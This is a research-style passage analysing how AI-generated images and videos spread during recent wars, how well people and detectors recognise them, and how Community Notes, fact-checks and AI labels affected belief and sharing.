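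Both columns also cover only posts that attracted enough attention to get a Helpful note, which a fake seen by 300 people would almost never get. So the figures compare successful AI fakes with other successful fakes, and leave out the thousands that few people saw. According to CONVEX, AI posts also tend to wait longer for a first note, which gives them more time to collect views before a correction can appear.

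### The virality share, worked through

Chrysidis and colleagues took a different approach. For each month they added up the reposts, likes and replies of every post, and called the top 1% of image posts viral. They did the same for videos. Then they calculated what they call the virality share:

virality share = AI's share of viral posts ÷ AI's share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a type of content is as common among the viral posts as among all the posts, and a value of 2 means that it is twice as common among the viral posts. The monthly values averaged 1.56 for AI images, 1.25 for AI videos, 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned videos.

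AI-generated images made up 16.3% of the image entries and were 1.56 times as common among the most viral ones, so roughly a quarter of the most viral misleading images were AI-generated. For videos, the same calculation gives 16% (12.8% times 1.25).

These figures are rough, mainly because 1.56 is an average of monthly ratios. A month in 2023 when AI images were rare counts as much as a month in 2025 when they were common. The same multiplication gives miscaptioned images 55% of the viral posts and edited ones 24%, which adds up to 104% with AI's 25%, so the real share for AI images could easily be a few points lower or higher.

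Each month's figure also rests on very few viral images. If the image entries were spread evenly over the 33 months from May 2023, when contributors could first attach notes to images, there would be about 2,000 a month, of which 20 would be viral. About three of those 20 would be AI images if AI images went viral as often as others, and about five at a virality share of 1.56. One more viral AI image would raise that month's virality share by about 0.3. The researchers acknowledge this volatility but note that AI images were over-represented in most months, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

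A bigger problem for measuring reach is that the score leaves out views and mostly counts likes. In the posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied, likes outnumbered reposts by about seven to one, so they would dominate the score. Likes are also where AI posts had their largest advantage in that study. In CONVEX, too, AI posts collect likes, while miscaptioned posts draw relatively more reposts and replies. AI posts' lead in views is therefore probably smaller than 1.56 suggests.

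The two studies do agree that, among fakes that somebody has flagged, AI fakes spread moderately further than others. The advantage is much smaller than lists of the most viewed war fakes suggest. A single AI video on such a list may have tens of millions of views, but the lists leave out ordinary fakes.

### Less believable, according to a language model

Drolsbach and colleagues also report that AI misinformation is "perceived as less believable" than other misinformation. This finding is based on ratings by a language model, Gemma 3, not by X's users. The researchers asked it how plausible each post would be to a general audience, and it rated 77% of AI posts as low in believability, compared with 62% of the others. They also told it that contributors had already flagged every post as misleading.

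Three trained people checked the model's ratings by looking at pairs of posts, one rated high and one low, and choosing the more believable. They mostly agreed with the model, so the ratings are sensible as judgements of plausibility, but nobody asked the users who saw the posts whether they believed them. Posts with higher believability ratings got fewer likes and views, but this doesn't show that AI fakes are harmless. Many AI posts were jokes or absurd pictures, which spread well. A clip of a missile hitting Tel Aviv has a different purpose, so the average for all AI posts is a poor guide to how many people believed it.

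### No dataset separates out the wars

None of these collections shows what share of war fakes were made with AI. Drolsbach and colleagues sorted posts by topic but had no category for war, so they presumably counted most fake air strikes as politics, along with other political fakes. CONVEX sorts by type of manipulation, not subject, and Brookings did not separate notes about the Iran war from the rest.

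The periods these studies cover are also a problem. Drolsbach and colleagues' data ends before the wars of 2025 began, and CONVEX ends in January 2026, a month before the war that produced the most AI fakes. Only Brookings covers that war, and its method is the crudest of the three.

Community Notes may also be particularly likely to miss war fakes, because people on opposite sides of a war seldom agree on a note. The AI picture of the ruined stadium in Rawalpindi still had no note when researchers checked, so a dataset of notes rated Helpful would have missed it. Such a dataset would be more likely to include a silly AI picture of a celebrity.

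So we don't know whether AI fakes spread further than old footage in wartime. The regression by Drolsbach and colleagues can't show this because it estimates a single AI effect for all topics. The effect could be larger in a war, when people badly want pictures of events that no one has filmed, or smaller, because there is already plenty of dramatic real footage of explosions.

The available war-specific figures come from newsrooms, which use different methods. In the autumn of 2023, AI seems to have featured in about 3% of BOOM's checks on the Gaza war and at most 16% of European ones, compared with roughly a quarter to a half of checks on the Iran war in March 2026. AI therefore appears to have grown from a marginal part of war fakery to a large part in two and a half years. It is less clear whether AI has overtaken miscaptioned footage. The Quint's figure suggests a near tie among the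 claims that reached Indian fact-checkers, while the European estimate suggests that other methods still account for most fakes.

Even a precise share wouldn't show whether AI adds to the supply of fakes or replaces older kinds. Suppose that 100 fakes circulate in one war, 5 of them AI-generated, and 100 in the next, 40 of them AI-generated. In that case, people have switched tools, and a generator that refused their requests might send many of them back to old footage. If the second war instead has 95 old clips and 63 AI fakes, the AI share is still about 40%, but the increase in AI fakes has added to the total, and refusing to make them might reduce it. We can't tell these cases apart using EDMO's data, because the number of fact-checking articles depends on the fact-checkers' capacity.

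Better figures would not be very hard to get. X's notes are public, and Chrysidis and colleagues have published their dataset and code, designed to take in new notes as X releases them. Somebody could pick out the posts about one war by date and place name, check a few hundred by hand, and compare how many views the AI fakes and the miscaptioned clips got. These figures would be specific to war, though they would still cover only X and only the fakes that contributors noticed.

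## Whether the images changed what people believe

No published study seems to have measured whether an AI-generated image changed anyone's beliefs about a real war, support for it, or behavior. People who say that the images sway opinion usually point to view counts. QOSHE's *Deepfakes are Already Shaping Opinions Around Conflicts* (2026), a copy of a Foreign Policy article from the third week of the Iran war, lists the people Iran was trying to influence: Iranians who doubted their government, foreign publics whose governments might press for peace, and Americans and Israelis who might tire of the fighting. The article's only evidence of success is that the fakes had millions of views. It acknowledges that most Americans already opposed the war, so the fakes can hardly have caused that opposition.

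### What pollsters asked about the Iran war

Pollsters questioned Americans repeatedly during the Iran war, but none seems to have asked whether people had seen the AI images or believed them. Pew Research Center led its 12 March 2026 newsletter with the fakes but had to use older surveys about AI in general. Its *AI images blur reality of Iran war* (2026) reports, for example, that 66% of Americans in 2024 were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

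A week later, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how long the war would last, a belief that videos of Iran hitting back might affect. It found that 54% expected at least six more months of fighting, including 68% of Democrats, while 58% of Republicans expected the war to end sooner. Democrats who expected a long war might have seen videos of Tel Aviv burning on TikTok, or they might have distrusted President Trump's account of how the war was going. The poll can't separate these explanations because it did not ask what people had seen.

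Pollsters could easily have asked people whether they had seen the clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, which would have avoided estimating viewers from view counts. In 2025 YouGov asked Americans this about an AI video in which Trump flies a fighter jet and drops sewage on protesters. *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* reports that 36% said they had already seen it. Such answers are imperfect, because people's memory of what they have scrolled past isn't very reliable.

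NewsGuard asks Americans whether they believe false claims, some of them based on AI images. For its *Reality Gap Index*, it shows 1,000 people three false statements that are spreading online and lets them answer "True", "False" or "Not Sure". beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims* reproduces the results for AI-generated pictures that appeared to show Trump and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with underage girls. In August 2025, 35% of respondents thought the pictures were authentic and 38% were unsure.

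The survey didn't measure how many respondents had seen the pictures before the pollster mentioned them. Many also knew that Trump and Epstein had been acquainted, and may have been judging the story more than the pictures. Because all three statements are false, the survey can't measure how well respondents tell true statements from false ones.

### The missing study

To test this directly, researchers could recruit people during a war, ask what they believe about it, and randomly assign them to scroll through one of four realistic feeds. The first would include an AI video of a city in ruins, the second would use old footage from another war to make the same claim, the third would make the claim only in text, and the fourth wouldn't mention it. A day later and again a month later, the researchers would ask participants how much damage the city has suffered, who is winning, and whether their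 government should help. They could also let participants give part of their payment to a relief charity.

Comparing people who saw the AI video with people whose feed didn't mention the claim would show whether the fake had any effect, and comparing them with people who saw the old footage would show what AI added. All participants should also judge some genuine war photographs, because the fake's main effect may be to make people doubt real ones.

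The groups would have to be large. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is), the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ effect size)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 per group, or 25,000 across the four groups. Small effects are plausible here, so a null result from a study with a few hundred participants would be very weak evidence that the images had no effect.

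The researchers would also face an ethical problem, because they would be spreading a falsehood about an ongoing war, and if they waited a month to correct it, some participants would believe it for that month. A platform could avoid this by hiding known AI war fakes from a random 1% of its users, then surveying them and a similar group whose feeds were unchanged. This would mislead no one who wouldn't have been misled anyway, and it would cover months of exposure. But the platform would have to agree, and the results might embarrass it.

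### Can people recognise the fakes?

An image can mislead people about an event only if some of them think it is real. Estimates of how many people make that mistake vary greatly, mainly because researchers choose very different pictures.

The best recent scores come from portraits. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a web experiment in which people looked at one face at a time and said whether it was real or AI. The fakes came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalyses the results, participants correctly identified 85.7% of the real photographs and 84.7% of the fakes. They took about 15% of the fakes for real, some 70 points below the rate for real photographs, which is very good discernment. They did better on Imagen's faces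 (88.9%) than on ChatGPT's (80.4%).

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found almost the opposite. The 165 participants classified sets of 20 images as real or AI-generated and averaged 54% correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. But Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, and the fakes came from the image generator Midjourney. Participants spent about seven seconds on each image, longer than many people spend on a picture in a feed.

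We can't infer much from either result about a video of an air strike. The closest experiment is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. They used two generators from 2024 to make pictures of six kinds of news scene, including war and conflict, and mixed them with real photographs from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and the Red Cross. Participants who judged these news scenes spotted only about 40% of the AI images.

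Those people sat in a quiet room in front of a 4K screen with no time limit, but they had no caption, account name or internet search to help them. The researchers had also sent some of the images through social media apps several times, or printed and photographed them, which blurs the details that give a fake away. Li and colleagues did not publish a separate score for war images, and their software had removed unsafe pictures, which probably excluded the bloodiest scenes.

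A score of 40% is worse than guessing, so these participants leaned towards calling things real. An earlier experiment with news pictures, *MiRAGeNews* (2024), found the same tendency, with people recognising 97% of real news items but only 45.8% of generated ones.

British adults leaned much less that way in an experiment by Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), reported in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*. The researchers gave 2,870 people an article about protests in California, with either the original agency photograph or a very similar picture from OpenAI's DALL-E. When the picture had no credit or label, participants could not tell the two apart. Of those who saw the real photograph, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the fake.

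The experiments are too different to show that people have become more suspicious since 2024. Adena and colleagues used one photograph and asked about AI only after people had read the article and could no longer study the picture. They also allowed no "unsure" answer, so some of the 47% were probably guessing.

Many people overrate their ability to recognise AI-generated media, at least in hard cases. In Verasight's November 2025 poll, *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*, 34% of Americans were fairly confident that they could recognise AI videos and another 11% were completely confident. In the portrait experiment, though, more confident people did tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38.

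*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that intelligence analysts got better at telling real images from fakes after an expert spent 30 minutes showing them examples. This is encouraging because earlier training had helped people spot fakes without helping them recognise real ones. But intelligence analysts examine images for a living, and hardly anyone else will take a 30-minute training session.

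All of these experiments used still images, while the most viewed fakes of the Iran war were videos. A fake war picture can also have an effect even if only some viewers believe it. If 60% of people fail to recognize an AI image in a quiet test setting, providers and platforms can't rely on viewers to spot fakes.

### Do fake videos persuade better than fake text?

*Deepfakes Fool Voters* summarizes experiments in which the political scientists Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,750 Americans either deepfakes of public officials or the same kind of misinformation as headlines or audio. It reports that the videos fooled people, but no more than the other formats did.

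Those deepfakes are now old, and better ones might be more convincing. In autumn 2024, researchers at Utah Valley University compared deepfakes with authentic videos. Most participants couldn't reliably tell them apart, and they rated the deepfakes as equally credible, trustworthy and impactful (summarised in Utah Valley University, 2026). This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a fake video can be as convincing as a real one without either being much more convincing than a well-written false headline.

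An experiment with fake videos of politicians did find a narrow change of opinion. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that the videos lowered people's opinion of politicians they liked, even when they realised that the video was fake. Ratings from people who already disliked the politician barely changed, because they had little room to fall. One video appeared to show Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, supporting the Capitol riot of 2021, but nobody became more favourable to the riot.

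This suggests that a deepfake of a general in wartime could damage him among his own side. The fake video of the Pakistani spokesman admitting the loss of two jets would be an example if Pakistanis had found it convincing. It suggests much less about a picture of a ruined stadium, which attacks nobody's reputation and makes a factual claim about a place most viewers have never visited. People may give up a vague idea about such a place more easily than an opinion of a politician they have followed for years, though no one has tested this.

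Text can change what people believe. False stories of an attack on Karachi port in May 2025 spread through television headlines and old footage, with little use of AI, and briefly made residents expect real strikes.

Laboratory comparisons leave out one advantage of pictures. In an experiment, everyone has to look at the headline as well as the video, but in a feed, people may scroll past the headline and stop for the explosion. If so, a fake video could change more minds than a fake headline just because more people notice it, even though the two are equally persuasive once noticed. The extra views that AI fakes get on X are modest evidence for this.

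### Sympathy and donations

Some AI war pictures, like the child under the rubble in Gaza, are made to arouse pity. Whether they do is separate from whether people can tell they are AI-generated, and it isn't obvious which way they would shift opinion. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025), a study of how generators depict the war in Ukraine, cites research on earlier wars in which seeing more of the fighting sometimes rallied people behind their government and sometimes turned them against the war.

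One experiment suggests that readers may think less of an outlet if they suspect its pictures are AI-generated. Adena and colleagues offered readers a newsletter from the outlet that had published the article. Between 36.5% and 39.3% signed up in every group, whether the picture was real or AI-generated, so the average effect was close to zero. But readers who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up than those who thought it was real, and they rated the outlet lower. Both differences appeared even when the photograph was authentic.

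Adena and colleagues randomly assigned the pictures but could not assign the beliefs, so their conclusion that beliefs drive behaviour goes a bit too far. Someone who already distrusts an outlet may be quicker to suspect its photographs, and would also be less likely to want its newsletter.

If the belief does cause even part of the gap, a charity that used an AI picture of a hungry child would lose support from donors who noticed, and a charity that used a real photograph would lose support from donors who wrongly suspected it was AI-generated. Saeed Ismail, the Gazan with the misspelt blanket, was raising money when strangers decided that he did not exist. But newsletter sign-ups are a poor proxy for donations, since a newsletter is free and no one's life depends on it.

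### Do warnings make people distrust real news?

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on trust, run with the German daily Süddeutsche Zeitung. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took a quiz. Half looked at three pairs of pictures and, for each pair, said whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. The other half saw real pictures and guessed which countries they came from.

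People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. Afterwards they were more worried about misinformation than the other half, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also trusted the news slightly less. Campante and colleagues put the fall at 0.05 standard deviations in their July 2026 presentation, while the abstract of their working paper gives 0.1. Average trust in the Süddeutsche, whose quiz they had just taken, fell by about 0.02 from about 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, so it remained close to the maximum.

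Their daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues argue that when everything becomes less reliable, a source that can sort real from fake becomes more valuable, even to people who trust it a little less than before. A second survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern about misinformation.

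The quiz strongly reminded participants that fakes are hard to spot. It reduced their trust slightly, and the accompanying worry seems to have faded within a year. But 94% of the participants subscribed to a respected newspaper. People without a trusted outlet might react to the same quiz by giving up on news or by following whichever influencer sounds most certain. The quiz also contained no war pictures and lasted about four minutes, while fakes of the Iran war kept appearing for weeks.

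### Small effects or hidden ones?

Some researchers argue that fakes mostly reach people who already agree with them and so change little. Others think the harm comes from the volume of fakes, their emotional effect and the general doubt they create, which an experiment that shows people a fake only once can't detect.

The sceptics have the stronger case on whether single images persuade people. The experiments on politicians found no shift in wider political beliefs. Many people who spread fakes during the India–Pakistan war were committed partisans who said openly that they did not care whether a video was true. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of AI literacy lessons, also cites work by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) showing that people come across misinformation online less often than commonly assumed.

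Widely viewed official propaganda has not produced majority support either. The White House said that its videos about the Iran war, which mixed strike footage with clips from films and games, had earned 2 billion impressions, and its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, treated this as a sign of public support. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions*, nobody had audited the figure, and a Reuters-Ipsos poll found that nearly 60% of Americans disapproved of the war. Disapproval might still have been higher without the videos.

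The claim that fakes reach only people who already agree with them is weaker. Emerson Brooking of DFRLab told the Reuters Institute that no major platform now limits people to content from accounts they follow, because algorithms choose much of what they see. A clip of a burning skyscraper can therefore reach someone who has never taken an interest in Iran, although sympathisers probably still see more of it because algorithms also learn what people like. The doubtful photographs that German newspapers bought reached ordinary readers with no particular loyalty to either side. Where people already agree, a stream of fake victories may keep them in favour of a war they would otherwise have turned against, and an experiment that measures only whether people change sides would miss this effect.

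In the experiment with the Pelosi video, some participants saw the fake twice. The researchers expected repetition to make the claims feel true, as it often does with false statements. It did not, but among Americans it further damaged the politician's reputation. This is only a hint that repetition matters, since a heavy TikTok user might see dozens of war clips in a week.

Military writers often cite a precedent from before generative AI. In 2014, as the Islamic State advanced on the Iraqi city of Mosul, it flooded social media with pictures of its convoys and its brutality under the hashtag #AllEyesOnISIS. Meier mentions the hypothesis that this contributed to the low morale of the city's defenders. If it did, the pictures worked on people who had good reason to fear an approaching army, whereas viewers far from the fighting are in a very different position.

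The evidence on emotion consists mostly of experts' concerns. Iran's supporters produced Lego-style animated videos, which nobody mistakes for footage. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that presenting war as a game could harden the rhetoric and lead to more harm to civilians. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator said that AI content "sticks around in the back of their mind" whether or not it looks realistic. Both claims are plausible, but neither is quantified. An experiment that tests only whether people recognize fakes would count such videos as harmless, since everyone would correctly call them fake.

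It is easier to test whether AI images have made people more doubtful in general. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS describes a collapse of trust in authentic documentation in Iran, and Alimardani and Rigot write of "permanent doubt". If AI images had made people everywhere less sure of what is real, surveys should show it. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation in Chicago, has repeatedly asked Americans how easy it is to know whether information is true. The share who found it easy was 31% in 2019, 41% in 2020, 36% in 2024 and 37% in August 2026, according to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026). The share fell by five points between 2020 and 2024, when good image generators arrived. But it was lower in 2019, before people could generate a realistic photograph from a text description, and the first five months of the Iran war made no visible difference.

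Trust in official information did change, but in opposite directions by party, which the change of president explains far better than AI does. AP-NORC (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% to 41% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%.

These surveys cover Americans, most of whom are far from any fighting, so they don't refute Alimardani's account of Iran. They also measure how people feel about information in general. A person can feel as sure as ever and still reject a real photograph, as people did when they dismissed the photograph of the graves at Minab. The finding that 47% of British readers mistook a real news photograph for AI suggests that people easily doubt real photographs once somebody raises the question.

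AI-generated images can do harm without changing anyone's mind. Dubberley said deepfakes have not altered his investigators' conclusions about possible war crimes, but they slow the work down. Investigators now have to establish that a picture isn't synthetic, as well as where and when it was taken.

### From 100 million views to changed beliefs

Three videos of the June 2025 war got 100 million views between them. The calculation below estimates how many people would come to believe something false if AI videos of a ruined Tel Aviv got that many views. It has a low, a middle and a high case, and all of its rates are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

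| Step | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Views per person (assumed) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| People reached | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Share who paid attention (assumed) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| People who paid attention | 5 million | 20 million | 60 million |
| Share of those who took it for real (assumed) | 25% | 50% | 70% |
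| People who took it for real | 1.25 million | 10 million | 42 million |
| Share of those who did not already believe the claim (assumed) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| People with a belief to change | 250,000 | 3 million | 21 million |
| Share of those who changed it (assumed) | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Changed beliefs | 5,000 | 300,000 | 4.2 million |

In the middle case, 100 million views change 300,000 people's beliefs, or one for every 333 views. If we also assume that a third of those people still held the false belief a month later, 100,000 would remain misinformed. That is a lot of people, but it equals only 0.1% of the headline view count.

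The high case is 840 times the low one, although none of the rates is absurd. Only the share of viewers who took the video for real has been tested much in experiments, and those used still pictures. Platforms could supply the views per person from their own records. Estimating the last two rates would require something like the missing study.

The table also leaves out people who recognised the fake, who number 10 million in the middle case. If 3% of them (also an assumed figure) became less willing to believe real footage of the war, that would be another 300,000 people, as many as the fake convinced. Any study that counted only those who were fooled would miss them.

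National polls are too imprecise to detect even the high case. If all 4.2 million people were American, they would be about 1.6% of the country's adults, which is less than the margin of error of about three points in a typical poll of 1,000 people.

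## How debunking, labels and detection fared

A correction can reduce the number of people a fake misleads only if it appears while the fake is still spreading or later reaches the people who saw it. In these wars, corrections often came late, and some kinds can also make people doubt things that are true.

### How long a Community Note takes

Chrysidis and colleagues measured how long contributors took to propose a first Community Note on pictures and videos on X. The median time was 11.7 hours for AI images, over two hours longer than for miscaptioned images.

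| Type of post | Median wait for a first note | Posts where raters settled on a note | Settled notes rated Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images | 11.7 hours | 30.5% | 69.4% |
| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 hours | 28.4% | 66.8% |
| Edited images | 8.5 hours | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| AI videos | 11.3 hours | 36.2% | 81.4% |
| Miscaptioned videos | 9.1 hours | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| Edited videos | 9.8 hours | 29.9% | 71.2% |

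Raters "settle" on a note when they reach a verdict, good or bad, but only notes rated Helpful appear under the post. Multiplying the last two columns suggests that about 21% of the AI images and 29% of the AI videos ever got a visible note, compared with 19% of miscaptioned images and 21% of miscaptioned videos. These figures are rough because one column counts posts and the other counts notes. The dataset leaves out fakes that no contributor wrote a note about, and including them would lower the shares. It also leaves out posts that their authors deleted, some perhaps because a note appeared, and including those could raise the shares.

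AI fakes waited longer for a note, but raters agreed about them more easily once somebody had written one. AI videos needed an average of 1.26 notes to get a first verdict, compared with 1.41 for miscaptioned videos. Chrysidis and colleagues think this is because AI pictures contain mistakes that anyone can check, and because links to detection tools give raters a common piece of evidence. People can agree on a mistake such as a missing face even when they disagree about the war. If this explanation is right, the advantage may shrink as generators make fewer mistakes.

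These averages cover every subject, and notes probably did worse in wartime. For example, only 17% of the misleading posts in the sample from the fighting between India and Pakistan had a note. According to a summary of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X's Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis*, the system's effectiveness varies greatly by region and language. Brookings says that a company can assign its own moderators to a crisis but cannot control which volunteers take part. The share of notes that raters found helpful has also fallen over time.

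X's AI note writers may have shortened the wait for notes, but they arrived only in the dataset's last months, so the medians mostly reflect a period when people wrote all the notes.

How much a wait of 11.7 hours matters depends on how fast a post gathers its views. Suppose new views arrive quickly at first and then tail off at a steady rate. The share of a post's lifetime views that come before the first note is then:

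share missed = 1 − ½^(wait ÷ time the post takes to get half its views)

| Time to get half its views (assumed) | Missed by a note after 9.4 hours | Missed by a note after 11.7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 98% |
| 6 hours | 66% | 74% |
| 24 hours | 24% | 29% |

The extra two hours for AI images make little difference. It matters more whether posts circulate for hours or for days, and for most viral posts hours seems more likely. The table also makes the notes look better than they are, because ordinary users can't see a proposed note until enough people have rated it.

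### Do notes reduce sharing?

In X's own tests during the pilot, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post, according to Chrysidis and colleagues. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, 2024) looked for the same effect on the whole platform, using posts with notes from July 2021 to April 2023. Notes became visible to everyone in the United States on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December, so they could compare posts from before and after each date.

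The researchers used two methods and found no effect of visible notes on the sharing of misleading posts. Because activity on X changes for many reasons, they first compared the before-and-after change for posts that contributors had called misleading with the change for posts that contributors had called accurate. Reposts and likes did not fall more for the misleading posts. The second method compared misleading posts whose notes appeared with misleading posts whose notes stayed hidden.

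Engagement fell after the worldwide launch for both accurate and misleading posts. The drop disappeared when the researchers looked only at accounts that had received notes both before and after the launch, so it apparently happened because contributors had started writing about different accounts.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes may arrive too late to affect the stage when posts spread fastest. That would fit X's tests. If a note makes people who see it 30% less likely to repost, but appears after three quarters of the reposts, total reposts fall by only 7.5%. A drop that small is hard to detect when some posts get a thousand times as many reposts as others. So the study doesn't show that notes have no effect on people who see them. The study period also ended a month before contributors could attach notes to images, and more than two years before AI note writers.

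### Professional fact-checks

Fact-checkers exposed some war fakes within days, including the burning tower in Bahrain. The 34 European organisations that answered EDMO's questionnaire for March 2026 published only about 50 articles each, or fewer than two a day, but this may have been enough to keep up with the prominent fakes. Together they published 665 articles about the Iran war that month, while the New York Times count of AI fakes in the war's first two weeks implies roughly 250 in a month. The comparison is rough, because the articles also covered other kinds of false claim and the count of fakes is a minimum. Fact-checkers could not keep up with the copies, or reach the people who had seen them. The fake radar picture, for example, was still on the Tehran Times account a month later.

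Fact-checkers depend on platforms to carry their findings to users, but Facebook did not apply AFP's rating of a similar clip to the Haifa video. Brookings reports that Meta has cut its investment in fact-checking and moved towards community notes.

Research on warnings in general suggests that corrections work on people who see them, but can also distort how people judge other posts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research. A review by Martel and Rand found that warnings beside false posts can be effective. Hoes and colleagues tested three ways of countering misinformation, and all three reduced belief in false claims but also made people more suspicious of true ones. Pennycook and colleagues found an "implied truth effect", in which people trust posts without a warning more because they assume someone has checked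 them.

In an older study of war news, Powell and colleagues found that a story's text influenced people's opinions about a military conflict, while its picture influenced what they intended to do, such as donate. If fakes work the same way, revealing that a picture of a hungry child is AI-generated might reduce donations without changing anyone's view of the war.

### What AI labels do to true and false posts

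An "AI-generated" label indicates how a picture was made, but viewers may take it as a sign of whether the caption is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this by asking 1,354 adults, about half from the United States and half from the EU, to judge whether the claims in news-style posts were true.

Each post paired a real or AI-generated picture with a true or false claim. Most of the posts came from fact-checking sites. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. One group of participants saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI picture, and a third saw some AI pictures without a label and some real photographs with one.

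| Post | Correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | Rose |
| True claim, AI picture | Fell |
| False claim, real picture | Fell |
| True claim, real picture | No significant change |

The results suggest that people treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The benefit was small. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with labeled AI pictures and 82.1% of those with unlabeled ones.

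Labels also failed to improve discernment, and may have slightly reduced it. Sensitivity, a statistic that is zero for someone who can't tell true claims from false ones, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. This is roughly equivalent to people accepting 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them.

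Some of this would matter less in a war, because AI pictures posted as war news are mostly false, so treating a label as a warning would usually be right. The exceptions include sharpened photographs of real events, such as the one of the pilot in Kuwait. The effect on real pictures with false captions would matter more, because miscaptioned images outnumber AI images by almost four to one among the misleading posts in CONVEX. If labels increased belief in a miscaptioned image by just over a quarter as much as they reduced belief in an AI one, the two effects would cancel out. For videos, with about six miscaptioned clips for every AI one, a sixth would be enough.

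The group that saw some wrong labels is the closest to real conditions. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube mostly rely on uploaders to disclose realistic AI pictures, and reposts of several AI pictures of Gaza had dropped the original disclosure. Participants in this group rejected fewer false claims with AI pictures than those who saw correct labels, as expected if they were following the labels. They also accepted more true claims with AI pictures. The two groups did not differ significantly on claims with real photographs, perhaps because too few of the photographs had a wrong label.

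Participants were poor at noticing how accurate the labels were. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% thought they had seen AI pictures without a label, and 48.9% thought some real pictures were labelled by mistake. The figures were only slightly higher in the group with wrong labels, at 72% and 52.8%. Asking directly about mistakes may have led participants to think there were some. Even so, 75.7% of the people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

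None of this research looked specifically at war pictures, and the researchers avoided clearly partisan posts. Someone who badly wants to see Tel Aviv in ruins may ignore a label.

Participants were also far too sceptical in general, rejecting about six in ten true claims by the estimate above. A mark that confirms real footage might therefore help more than another warning about fakes. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice when a file's C2PA metadata supports it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend looking for more ways to certify authentic material.

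### Detectors on newer images

Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on 10,866 AI images from X and an equal number of real but miscaptioned ones, dated from 2023 to 2025. Three of the systems were specialised detectors, and three were general models that accept images as well as text. Guessing would classify 50% of the images correctly. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, classified 70% correctly, and the worst, a specialised detector called SPAI, classified 58%.

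All six missed more AI images as time went on. These are the four systems with the clearest before-and-after figures:

| System | Kind | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 | Real images wrongly flagged, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialised detector | 75% | 39% | 31% |
| BFree | Specialised detector | 71% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General model | 82% | 62% | 31% |
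| Grok 4.1 Fast | General model | 61% | 46% | 21% |

The share of real images that the systems wrongly flagged as AI hardly changed. By late 2025 RINE flagged 39% of the AI images and around 30% of the real ones, so a flag was almost no help in telling them apart.

The test also makes the systems look more useful than they would be in practice, because half of its images were AI-generated. In CONVEX, the share among misleading images was about 16%. GPT-5-mini caught 55% of the AI images in the test and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. At those rates, in a set of 1,000 misleading images that included 160 AI images, it would flag 88 AI images and about 126 real ones, so nearly six in ten of the images it flagged would be real.

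Detectors that wrongly flag authentic photographs as AI-generated are dangerous in a war, which produces many photographs that somebody wants to discredit. In October 2023 Jackson Hinkle cited a free detector's result to dispute a photograph of a burned body. Brookings notes that self-described open-source investigators have used supposed detection tools in the same way during the Iran war.

The test inherits the labelling errors in CONVEX, which affect about one AI image in eleven. Gemma 3's score may have been raised because it helped to assign those labels, although it also saw the notes when it did so. The general models are now a generation or more old, and newer ones have beaten young adults at recognising AI portraits.

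Specialised detectors and general models failed on different pictures. All three specialised detectors missed a clean AI image of the pope with a rainbow flag, while the general models caught it, presumably because the scene was so unlikely. This advantage probably helps less with war fakes, because a bombed street in a city under attack is plausible.

### Checking for a watermark

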